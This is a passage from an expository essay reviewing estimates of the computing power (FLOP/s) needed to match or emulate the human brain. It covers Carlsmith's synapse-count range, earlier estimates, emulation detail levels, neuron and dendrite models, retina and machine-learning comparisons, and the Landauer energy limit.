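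For learning, he allows between less than one and 100 operations per synaptic event. He regards this as one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate. For instance, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may learn by adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses, and it has many more channels than synapses.

Carlsmith adds nothing to his estimate for the remaining signals. Neurons release some signaling molecules rarely, perhaps one packet per 400 spikes, and the molecules then drift slowly across groups of cells. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons and seem to process some information, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. Even if a glial cell needed as many FLOP/s as a neuron, including glia would roughly double the total at most, which makes little difference to a range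 this wide.

Carlsmith's case is weaker for electrical synapses, the direct contacts through which current flows from one neuron to another. These pass signals continuously, so a computer might have to update them every millisecond. If ordinary synapses receive one spike per second, electrical ones would have to be more than 1,000 times rarer to need less computation in total. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know that they are, and relies mainly on his impression that neuroscientists think electrical synapses play a minor role.

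Adding the ranges for transmission, firing decisions and learning gives roughly 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith drops the threes to avoid suggesting false precision and reports 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. The three ranges are nearly identical, but this doesn't show that they confirm one another. He started from one operation per synaptic event and then asked what 10 to 100 times as many would cover. He calls his low and high choices "neither principled nor fully independent". The range is best read as covering models that might be adequate, and Carlsmith gives no probability that it contains the right answer.

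### Why earlier estimates came out higher

Earlier writers did the same multiplication with other inputs. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, multiplied 10<sup>15</sup> synapses by 10 spikes per second to get 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. Bostrom used 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 spikes per second and 5 bits per spike to get 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which he gave as 10<sup>17</sup>. In 1999 Kurzweil estimated 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, from 10<sup>14</sup> connections each performing 200 calculations per second. In 2005 he proposed an upper bound of 10<sup>19</sup> for simulating a particular personality, allowing 1,000 calculations per synaptic event to account for interactions between signals in a neuron's dendrites.

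The last column of this table repeats each calculation with Carlsmith's firing rates and leaves the other inputs alone.

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per spike | Published total | Total at 0.1 to 1 spike per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10 | 1 | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 100 | 5 | 10<sup>17</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
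| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10<sup>14</sup> | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10<sup>14</sup> | about 100 to 200 | 1,000 | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 5 | about 50 | 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> to 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

With the lower rates, every total falls within Carlsmith's range. Merkle's, Bostrom's and Kurzweil's 1999 totals differ from a simple count at one operation per spike mostly or entirely because of the firing rate. Sarpeshkar's total is high mainly because he counts 50 operations per spike (the 40 for the curve, about 10 for learning and one for a multiplication). Kurzweil's later figure uses a high firing rate and even more operations per spike.

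An average of 100 spikes per second can't be right if Lennie's calculation is roughly correct, since an average of 13 would already use more energy than the whole body does. But the old figures are easier to defend as clock speeds. Kurzweil's 2005 calculation used a "reset time" of five milliseconds, which allows at most 200 spikes per second, and Bostrom describes his 100 as equivalent to following the brain in steps of 10 milliseconds. If a computer had to update every synapse at every step, 100 or 200 updates per second would be reasonable and perhaps too low.

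Bostrom multiplied by 5, the number of bits he assigned to each signal, as if each bit needed its own operation. In 1996 Robert Freitas, who writes on nanotechnology, instead calculated 10<sup>14</sup> bits per second for the brain and divided by 64, because supercomputers handle numbers 64 bits at a time. This gave him only about 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. In Carlsmith's simple model, one 8-bit addition handles the whole signal, so there is no reason to multiply or divide by the number of bits.

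### What the agreement is worth

Published estimates of this kind run from about 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, and several well-known ones are close to 10<sup>16</sup>. Some of the agreement is accidental. Merkle's figure and Kurzweil's first one differ by only a factor of two because Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses, while Kurzweil assumed a firing rate twenty times as high.

Even if the inputs had matched, agreement between the estimates would be weak evidence, because the simple counts all share the same assumptions. They assume that the right thing to count is the arrival of spikes at synapses, and that each arrival takes one or a few operations to simulate. If synapses or dendrites do far more than this, all the simple counts are too low.

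They could also all be too high. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> transistors and a clock that ticks about 10<sup>9</sup> times a second. Somebody who didn't understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that it performs 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10<sup>14</sup>, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high. The error comes from counting an operation for each small part, when one useful operation takes a great many parts working together.

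Neurons may work together in a similar way. Wärnberg and Kumar suggested in 2017 that about ten variables could describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Bostrom had already argued that the brain is highly redundant, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He concluded that the true requirement could be much lower than 10<sup>17</sup> but not much higher. Redundancy supports only the possibility of a lower figure, while the upper limit depends on his assumption that simple units can replace neurons, which he called a good bet.

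Merkle tried to estimate the brain's computing power from its energy use instead of counting synapses and spikes. Each time a spike travels one millimeter along a typical small insulated axon, the membrane loses and regains its electrical charge, which takes about 5 × 10<sup>-15</sup> joules. If the brain uses 10 watts for this, its spikes can travel a total of 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> millimeters per second. To convert distance into operations, he assumed that a signal passes one synapse per millimeter, because a person can recognize an image in the time it takes a signal to cross at most 100 synapses and about 100 millimeters of brain.

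This gave him 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, fairly close to his count of 10<sup>16</sup>. But the spacing of synapses along one route through the brain differs from the spacing of all the synapses on a branching axon. If an axon made only one synapse per millimeter, it would have to be a meter long to make 1,000 of them, and the brain's 86 billion neurons would have 86 million kilometers of axon, more than half the distance to the Sun. So the energy calculation limits how far spikes travel much better than it limits how many synapses they reach. Merkle's final range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> also draws on an estimate from the retina.

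### Enough, necessary and equivalent

Carlsmith thinks it is more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain at the tasks it performs, given the right software, which he warns could be very difficult to create. He puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is required at less than 10 percent. Both probabilities are his own judgments, informed by other methods as well as by the count of signals. His training is in philosophy, and he consulted more than 30 experts, but he warns that the way he found them may have favored people who expect low requirements.

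These two judgments allow a probability of up to about 50 percent that the requirement lies between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>21</sup>. The top of that range is a million times the bottom, or about 20 doublings of computing power. Those doublings would take 30 years at 18 months each, but a century at five years each, which is more than the time left before 2100.

Carlsmith thinks 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is probably enough for some program to do everything a brain can do, given a computer with enough memory and bandwidth. He does not claim that this much is necessary, because the brain may be wasteful and a more efficient program might need less. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, expected that for at least some tasks the brain uses most of its resources and is close to maximally efficient. If so, the brain's own computation would be a guide to the minimum needed, but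 Carlsmith did not investigate this possibility.

Computing power "equivalent to the brain" can mean several things. If it means speed at arithmetic, the brain is equivalent to less than a hundredth of a FLOP/s, because a person with pencil and paper needs several minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers. It can also mean the least computing power that could match a brain at every task, or the amount needed to match it by similar internal steps, which depends on how similar the steps have to be. Finally, it can mean the amount needed by a program that engineers could realistically find. This could be far more than the minimum, because the program that needs the least may be one that no training method would ever produce.

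## How much biological detail a simulation must include

Carlsmith's range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s assumes that a model of the brain can leave out most of what happens inside each cell. If it can't, it will need more computing power, and how much more depends on the level of detail, meaning the smallest biological parts the model represents. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, adapted from a scheme John Fiala presented at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. The levels range from functional modules of the kind found in classic AI programs to quantum interactions within and between molecules. The table gives the eight levels for which they estimate the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time. The last column shows when $1 million would buy that much computing power if either the faster or the slower of two trends in their data continued unchanged.

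| Level | What the model represents | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> | 50 | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes | 10<sup>18</sup> | 8,000 | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10,000 | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules (the metabolome) | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> | 2044 or 2087 |
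| 7 | Concentrations of proteins | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>7</sup> | 2048 or 2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>8</sup> | 2052 or 2100 |
| 9 | Where in the cell the complexes are | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> | 2063 or 2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2111 or 2201 |

Sandberg and Bostrom calculate the FLOP/s by multiplying the number of simulated elements by the operations each needs per time step and by the number of steps per second. At level 3, for example, 10<sup>13</sup> connections × 1 operation × 100 steps per second gives 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. At level 10, a computer simulates 10<sup>25</sup> molecules in steps of one femtosecond (10<sup>-15</sup> seconds), with 1,000 operations per molecule per step.

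Two of the entries don't match their own inputs. Level 4 assumes 10<sup>15</sup> connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps per second, which gives 10<sup>19</sup> rather than the published 10<sup>18</sup>, an inconsistency that Carlsmith points out. Level 5 assumes 10<sup>15</sup> compartments (short stretches of neuron) and 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, which gives 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, a tenth of the published figure. Neither error matters much to a forecast for 2100, since Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a factor of ten moves the date by only about five years.

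The choice of level matters far more. Near the bottom of the table, even estimates for a single level can differ greatly. Carlsmith cites a 2018 talk in which the neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that a real-time molecular simulation of the brain would need about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP/s. The table's entry for level 10 is 25 trillion times higher.

### Where the detail can stop

A model can ignore the smaller parts of a system when the larger parts follow rules of their own, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. For example, an emulator of an old games console tracks the console's bits and ignores its electric currents, because small variations in the currents don't change the bits. A turbulent fluid lacks scale separation, so predicting the large swirls requires simulating the small ones. If the brain has no scale separation at any level, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

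Sandberg and Bostrom asked their workshop participants which level an emulation would need. The consensus was levels 4 to 6. Two participants hoped that a higher-level model would be enough. Two others thought that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, but that later ones could mostly run at level 4 or 5 once researchers had learned what to leave out. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual's brain, and that level 6 or lower was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels and cell chemistry contribute.

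This was an informal poll of a small group. Sandberg and Bostrom thank only 13 participants by name, including Merkle, Freitas, Hanson, the philosopher Toby Ord, and people who work on brain scanning and computational neuroscience. Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects, which is plausible because a neuroscientist who thought emulation hopeless would have had little reason to go. Also, the question was about emulating a brain, which is harder than building a general AI.

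### What one simulated neuron costs

Most models at level 4 treat the neuron as a single point with a voltage. The simplest in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V<sub>rest</sub>) + R × I.

V is the voltage, V<sub>rest</sub> its resting value, I the incoming current and R the membrane's resistance. The constant τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back toward rest. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. In a 2004 comparison that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich estimated that simulating an integrate-and-fire neuron for one millisecond takes 5 operations.

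The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from 1952, describes the ion channels that produce the spike:

C dV/dt = I − g<sub>Na</sub>m<sup>3</sup>h(V − E<sub>Na</sub>) − g<sub>K</sub>n<sup>4</sup>(V − E<sub>K</sub>) − g<sub>L</sub>(V − E<sub>L</sub>).

C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. The three subtracted terms are the currents of sodium, potassium and everything else that leaks through. Each g is the channels' maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels' gates are open, and each has its own equation that depends on the voltage. When the model was new, working out one spike took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator. By Izhikevich's count, the model takes 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond.

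Izhikevich's own model, from 2003, keeps the voltage v and adds one variable u for the neuron's recovery after a spike:

dv/dt = 0.04v<sup>2</sup> + 5v + 140 − u + I, du/dt = a(bv − u).

Eugene Izhikevich's neuron model needs 13 operations to simulate a millisecond of activity, about a hundredth of what the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs. In his comparison, it reproduced 21 features of real neurons' firing, against 19 for Hodgkin-Huxley and 3 for integrate-and-fire. He was evaluating his own model, however. The model also contains no ion channels, so it couldn't predict the effect of a drug that blocks one. Still, the comparison shows that reducing computation a hundredfold need not make a simulated neuron's firing less realistic.

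Simple models have also done fairly well at predicting when real neurons fire. Carlsmith cites an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold that predicted about 60 percent of the spikes in one type of cortical neuron and 82 percent in another. No model could reach 100 percent, because a neuron doesn't respond identically to the same input twice. However, the experimenters injected random current into cells outside a living brain, and injecting current directly into the cell body bypasses whatever the dendrites do.

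Multi-compartment models also include the dendrites. The modeler divides the neuron into compartments short enough that the voltage is nearly uniform within each, and gives each its own version of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. In a heavily branched neuron, a compartment may be only 10 micrometers long. Sandberg and Bostrom allow roughly one compartment per synapse, or 10<sup>15</sup> for the brain. At 1,200 operations per millisecond for each compartment, the simulation needs 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. An appendix to their roadmap gives 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> for the same calculation, apparently because they mistook operations per millisecond for operations per second.

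### Time steps and spikes

Suppose a whole brain has 10<sup>11</sup> point neurons with 10<sup>4</sup> synapses each, updating a synapse takes 10 operations, and neurons fire once per second on average.

| Part of the model | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| All neurons, Izhikevich model | 1.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| All neurons, Hodgkin-Huxley model | 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| All synapses, updated every millisecond | 10<sup>19</sup> |
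| All synapses, updated only when a spike arrives | 10<sup>16</sup> |

If the program updates every synapse at every step, synapses account for more than 98 percent of the computation whichever neuron model it uses, because there are 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons. Switching from the Izhikevich neuron model to the Hodgkin-Huxley model therefore adds about 1 percent to the total.

Updating synapses only when neurons spike removes 99.9 percent of the computation they need. Synapses then take almost nine-tenths of the remaining computation with Izhikevich's neuron model, but less than a tenth with the Hodgkin-Huxley model. So the common claim that synapses take up most of the computation in a brain simulation is true of programs that update everything at every step, but only sometimes true of programs that update synapses only on spikes.

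A program can also update neurons only when spikes arrive. An event-driven simulation keeps a queue of future spikes and jumps from one to the next. Between spikes, the voltage of an integrate-and-fire neuron decays toward rest along a known curve, so the program can calculate its value at the next spike directly. But a neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, gets a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average. The program would have to update it 10,000 times a second, ten times as often as with one-millisecond steps, and would also have to manage the queue. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that the two methods are about equally fast for highly connected networks. Carlsmith cites a 2009 simulator that combined them, updating neurons every millisecond and synapses only on spikes.

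Neither method reduces the memory requirement much. The computer has to store every synapse, even when it is inactive, and Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8 bytes for each, 4 to record what it connects and 4 for its current state. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains are now memory capacity and the rate at which processors can exchange data, rather than processing power. A human brain has about 1,000 times as many synapses as a mouse brain, so simulating one at the same level of detail as their simple mouse model would take about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s and 1,000 to 2,000 terabytes of memory. On these figures, a thousand of today's graphics chips could do the arithmetic, but it would take 4,000 to 7,000 to hold the model in memory.

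### Learning

All of these totals could apply to a brain that never learns. Sandberg and Bostrom compare an emulation with fixed synapses to a severely confused person who can't form new memories. Such an emulation wouldn't be a general AI, because most intellectual work lasting more than a few minutes requires remembering what one did earlier.

How much data and computation a simulation needs to include learning depends on the learning rule. The simplest rules use only a synapse's current weight. Others compare the times at which the two neurons fired, to within 5 milliseconds, and so need a record of recent spikes. The most detailed models track more than 30 substances inside the synapse, and biologists have identified about 200 that are involved in changing its strength. Many of these may redundantly perform the same few functions. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very likely that a weight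 alone is too simple and that a handful of variables per synapse would cover most of what biologists observe.

Suppose a model does have to follow all 200 substances at each of 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. At one byte each, it would need 200,000 terabytes of memory, 25 times the entry for level 4. The FLOP/s needed depend on how fast the chemistry is. At 1,000 operations per substance, updating everything 10,000 times a second takes 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s, but updating it once a minute takes only about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Lasting memories require neurons to switch genes on and off, which takes minutes to hours, so a program could update this part of the model much less often than the voltages.

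### Dendrites

Dendrites provide the best evidence that simple models are too simple. A point-neuron model adds up its inputs as if they all arrived at the cell body. Real dendrites have their own voltage-sensitive channels, so several inputs that arrive together on one branch can trigger a local spike and have a much larger effect than they would if they were spread out. In 2017, a team recording from living animals found that dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

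In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues measured a neuron's complexity by finding how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate it. They fed random inputs to 1,278 synapses on a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the cortex, and trained networks to predict the model's output from those inputs. Small networks failed, but one with seven layers of 128 channels each predicted the model's spikes to the millisecond with high accuracy and explained about 95 percent of the variation in its voltage.

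They then removed the NMDA receptor, a type of channel that opens fully only if the membrane around it is already excited. Without it, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from this receptor and the way it makes nearby inputs reinforce one another.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the large network needs. The first layer processes the last 35 milliseconds of input, which takes 1,278 × 35 × 128 multiplications, or 5.7 million, for every millisecond of simulated time. The other six layers together take another 3.4 million. Counting an addition with each multiplication, the total is about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

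Simulating the neuron directly would take much less computation, however. By Sandberg and Bostrom's rule of one Hodgkin-Huxley compartment per synapse, a neuron with 1,278 synapses needs about 1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s, less than a tenth of what the network uses. Beniaguev and colleagues say that their network gives only an upper bound and that a much smaller one may exist. The total also assumes that every neuron is as complicated as the one in the experiment, but the cerebellum holds about 80 percent of the brain's neurons, and most of those are tiny cells with a few short dendrites. If only the 20 percent outside the cerebellum are that complicated, the total drops to 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, even with the same network.

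The network may also capture a lot of behavior that doesn't matter. Carlsmith observes that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can do whatever a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues propose testing this directly by training a single living neuron on a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would be very strong evidence that simple models miss most of what neurons do. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very skeptical that it would.

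In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers had reached a similar total, about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, in an estimate that also allowed for computation in dendrites. The agreement is only weak evidence that the total is right, because Dettmers too treated the neuron as a kind of deep network and counted the network's arithmetic. His total would therefore include the same sort of waste.

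Other researchers have used much simpler networks. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues predicted the output of a detailed model neuron with a two-layer network, which explained 94 percent of the variation, compared with 82 percent for a single layer. Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith's project, offered a general reason to expect modest computing requirements. If each dendritic branch adds up its inputs and transforms the sum, the number of transformations is limited, because a tree can't have more branching points than inputs. Suppose an addition takes 1 operation and a transformation takes 10. A point neuron with 1,000 inputs then needs 1,010 operations, while a neuron with ten branches of 100 inputs each needs 1,120. Even a neuron with as many transformations as inputs needs only about 11 times as many operations as the point neuron.

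That comparison assumes that the program processes every input at every step. If it processes inputs only when spikes arrive, dendrites seem to add far more to the computation. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second gets about one spike per millisecond, which takes one addition to process. If the program must also recalculate 100 dendritic branches every millisecond, at 10 operations each, the total rises from 1 operation per millisecond to about 1,000. For 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, this is still only 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. To reach 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, active dendrites would have to be about 10,000 times more complicated than this. Carlsmith considers dendrites probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require, and I think this arithmetic supports his view.

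### Chemicals that spread between cells

Zanichelli and colleagues note that most brain models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that spread through the tissue and change how whole groups of neurons behave. These chemicals matter because they can switch the same network from one pattern of firing to another. Fiala argues for level 6 partly because of this kind of chemical signaling.

Including them may not take much computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest dividing the brain's volume into small cubes and storing the chemical concentrations in each. A brain of 1.4 liters contains 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> cubes with sides of 10 micrometers. (They print 10<sup>18</sup> instead of 10<sup>12</sup>, which doesn't match their own formula.) If each cube holds 100 chemicals, and the program updates each chemical 100 times a second using 10 operations per update, the total is 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup>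 FLOP/s, far below the 10<sup>25</sup> for level 6. Level 6 requires more because it tracks chemicals inside every compartment of every neuron, while this model tracks them only in the space between cells.

Glia probably wouldn't add much computation either, but nobody knows what a model of them has to reproduce.

### Signals between cells

Carlsmith's count assumes that only the signals between cells matter. This is a good guide to what a model has to get right, but it doesn't determine how much computation that takes. Suppose a protein builds up in a neuron as it fires and makes the neuron less excitable an hour later. The model has to include this effect, but it can do so with one slowly changing number instead of tracking the protein's molecules. If a neuron's signals depended instead on the separate states of thousands of proteins, a model would have to track all of those states just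 to reproduce the signals.

Noise is a reason to doubt that the brain depends on such fine detail. The parts of a synapse are so small that random changes in the number of molecules disturb their chemistry. Sandberg argued in 2013 that a brain sensitive to such tiny differences would behave erratically. A model may need the right statistics for these molecules, but it is hard to see how it could need their individual positions.

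Studies of small circuits partly support the same conclusion. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that move the stomach's muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit and found that very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties produced nearly the same rhythm, so a model doesn't need one particular set of values to reproduce it. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that the real cells also move smoothly from one mode of operation to another, and that most computational models can't do this. A model can therefore match a circuit under the conditions tested and still lack mechanisms that matter under other conditions.

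Experts who look at the same evidence disagree partly because they start from different defaults. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for proof that it needs more detail. Others, such as Stephen Larson, who works on simulating a worm with 302 neurons, would plan for the worst case until somebody shows that a simplification is safe. Sandberg and Bostrom propose testing simplifications by simulating a small piece of brain in as much detail as possible, then removing details one at a time to see when its behavior changes. The detailed simulation would first have to match the living tissue, or the test would only show which details affect the simulation's behavior.

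## Checks on the estimate from machine performance, energy and communication

Nobody has established which details of a neuron a model can leave out, so it helps to have estimates that don't depend on the answer. One approach starts from a task that both a machine and part of the brain can do, and scales up from that part to the whole brain. Others start from the brain's energy use or the rate at which its neurons exchange signals.

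### Scaling up from the retina

In the 1980s Moravec looked for nervous tissue whose work a computer could already do, and chose the retina, the thin sheet of cells at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through several layers to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibers form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell responds to one small patch of the image. In Moravec's account, it signals an edge (a difference in light across the patch) or motion (a difference over time). Robot vision programs also detected edges and motion, and Moravec knew how much computing they needed.

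The calculation appears in Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a motion at one point. The retina handles a million points about ten times a second, so matching it takes

100 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 10 = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second.

A human brain has about 100,000 times the volume of a retina, so scaling by volume gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec used this figure, equal to 100 million MIPS, in his forecasts.

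Moravec's estimate works out at 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed spikes in a second. He had in mind efficient programs that do the work of about a thousand neurons at once. His figure is therefore an estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's performance, and emulating the brain could require far more.

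The result depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina to the brain. Moravec first used the number of neurons and got 10<sup>13</sup>, though the round numbers in his 1998 chapter, 10<sup>8</sup> neurons in the retina and 10<sup>11</sup> in the brain, would give only 10<sup>12</sup>. He later switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10<sup>14</sup>. Scaling by volume is also uncertain, since Sarpeshkar put the retina at 0.4 cubic centimeters, which makes the brain only about 4,000 times as large and the total 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>. Scaling by synapses gives 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>. Carlsmith gets an overall range of 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> from the same starting figure.

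That starting figure is also incomplete, because Moravec did not count several of the retina's functions. The retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to changes in brightness and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another.

### Neural-network models of the retina

More recent models, built to predict exactly when ganglion cells fire, need far more computing. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer neural network to predict the responses of salamander ganglion cells to natural images. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, compared with only 0.8 for the retina's own reliability from one trial to the next. The network uses about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s to predict one cell.

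Adding cells takes little extra computation, because only the network's last layer has to grow. Carlsmith assumes that one network could serve 2,500 cells, which comes to about 10<sup>7</sup> FLOP/s per cell and 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s for a million cells. If each network served only ten cells, as in a typical experiment, the total would be 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. A network that Batty and colleagues trained on primate cells in 2017 needs about 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s. If every cell needed its own copy, the retina would need 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s.

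These totals are 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's. Scaled up to the brain, they give 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, a range mostly above Carlsmith's estimate from counting signals. He treats this as only weak evidence that his count is too low, because the researchers chose the size of their networks and nobody has shown that smaller ones would fail. The salamander network's input is a black-and-white patch of 50 × 50 pixels, while an image classifier can process ten color pictures of 224 × 224 pixels per second with about half as much computation. The classifier must both detect edges and identify the objects in the picture. Predicting every spike may be harder than extracting the information they carry.

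### Vision, speech and translation

The classifier in that comparison is EfficientNet-B2, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The right label is among its top five guesses about 95 percent of the time, roughly the human rate on the same test. The classifier uses 10<sup>9</sup> operations per picture. People can recognize about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s.

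To scale this up, Carlsmith compares the classifier with the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. The whole-brain figure is

10<sup>10</sup> × k / s,

where s is the share of the brain's capacity that goes into this kind of recognition, and k is how much larger the classifier would have to be to match people fully. He puts the visual cortex at 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. If recognition takes a tenth of that capacity and k is 10, the brain needs 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. If it takes a hundredth and k is 100, the answer is 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup>. His high estimate uses 1 percent of the primary visual cortex alone and a k of 1,000, which gives 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

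He calls these values for s and k "very made-up". Networks trained to classify pictures can account for about half of the explainable variation in how neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex fire, which is some reason to think that s isn't tiny. But the visual cortex does many other things. In mice, its activity also reflects how the animal is moving and where it believes it is in a maze. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and the question might not have an answer.

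The value of k is just as uncertain. Classifiers can fail on pictures altered slightly to fool them, and when researchers tested several on a new set of everyday photographs, performance fell by 40 to 45 percent. The estimate also depends on the choice of task. A program that also locates each object in a picture uses about 300 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. Starting from that program would raise the high estimate to about 10<sup>20</sup>, unless locating objects also takes a larger share of the brain.

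In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler made similar comparisons with deep-learning systems for language. Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which transcribes speech about as accurately as people do, needs roughly 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker. Drexler assumed that the same task occupies more than 0.1 percent of the brain, so the whole brain would need at most 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. Google's translation system needs about 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. Drexler assigned translation 1 percent of the brain, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. Kurzweil had used the same method in 2005 with a program that locates sounds. It needed 10<sup>11</sup> calculations per second, and he thought it did the work of 0.1 percent of the brain, which gives 10<sup>14</sup>.

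### Where scaling from one region can fail

All of these estimates assume that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing for its size as the part a machine has matched. The retina is an unusual sample because it learns less than the cortex, its neurons have fewer connections, and signals mostly flow through it in one direction. If learning takes a lot of computation, scaling up from the retina will miss it. Moravec argued that the bias could run the other way, because vision matters so much to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average neural tissue. Several retina specialists whom Carlsmith interviewed were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from it.

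A selection effect may also make the totals too low. The method works only for jobs that machines already do well, and engineers with limited computers are likely to succeed first at the jobs that need the least computing. Planning a research project may need much more computing per cubic centimeter of brain than transcribing speech does.

These estimates will also be too low if the brain is badly suited to the chosen task. Anyone who scaled up from mental arithmetic, for example, would conclude that the brain needs almost no computing power. Carlsmith considers recognizing objects a fairer test, because animals have always had to spot food and predators. Translating written sentences is a much more recent skill, so Drexler's second comparison may have some of the same problem.

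### The energy limit

A limit from physics can be applied without knowing what each region does. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0. The cell goes from two possible states to one, so its entropy (k times the logarithm of the number of possible states) falls by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, by the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this takes at least kT ln 2 of heat.

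The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin. At that temperature, erasing a bit takes at least

1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules.

The brain uses 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. The true number must be lower, since by one rough estimate 40 percent of the energy goes to upkeep such as making proteins, but this makes little difference to such a high limit.

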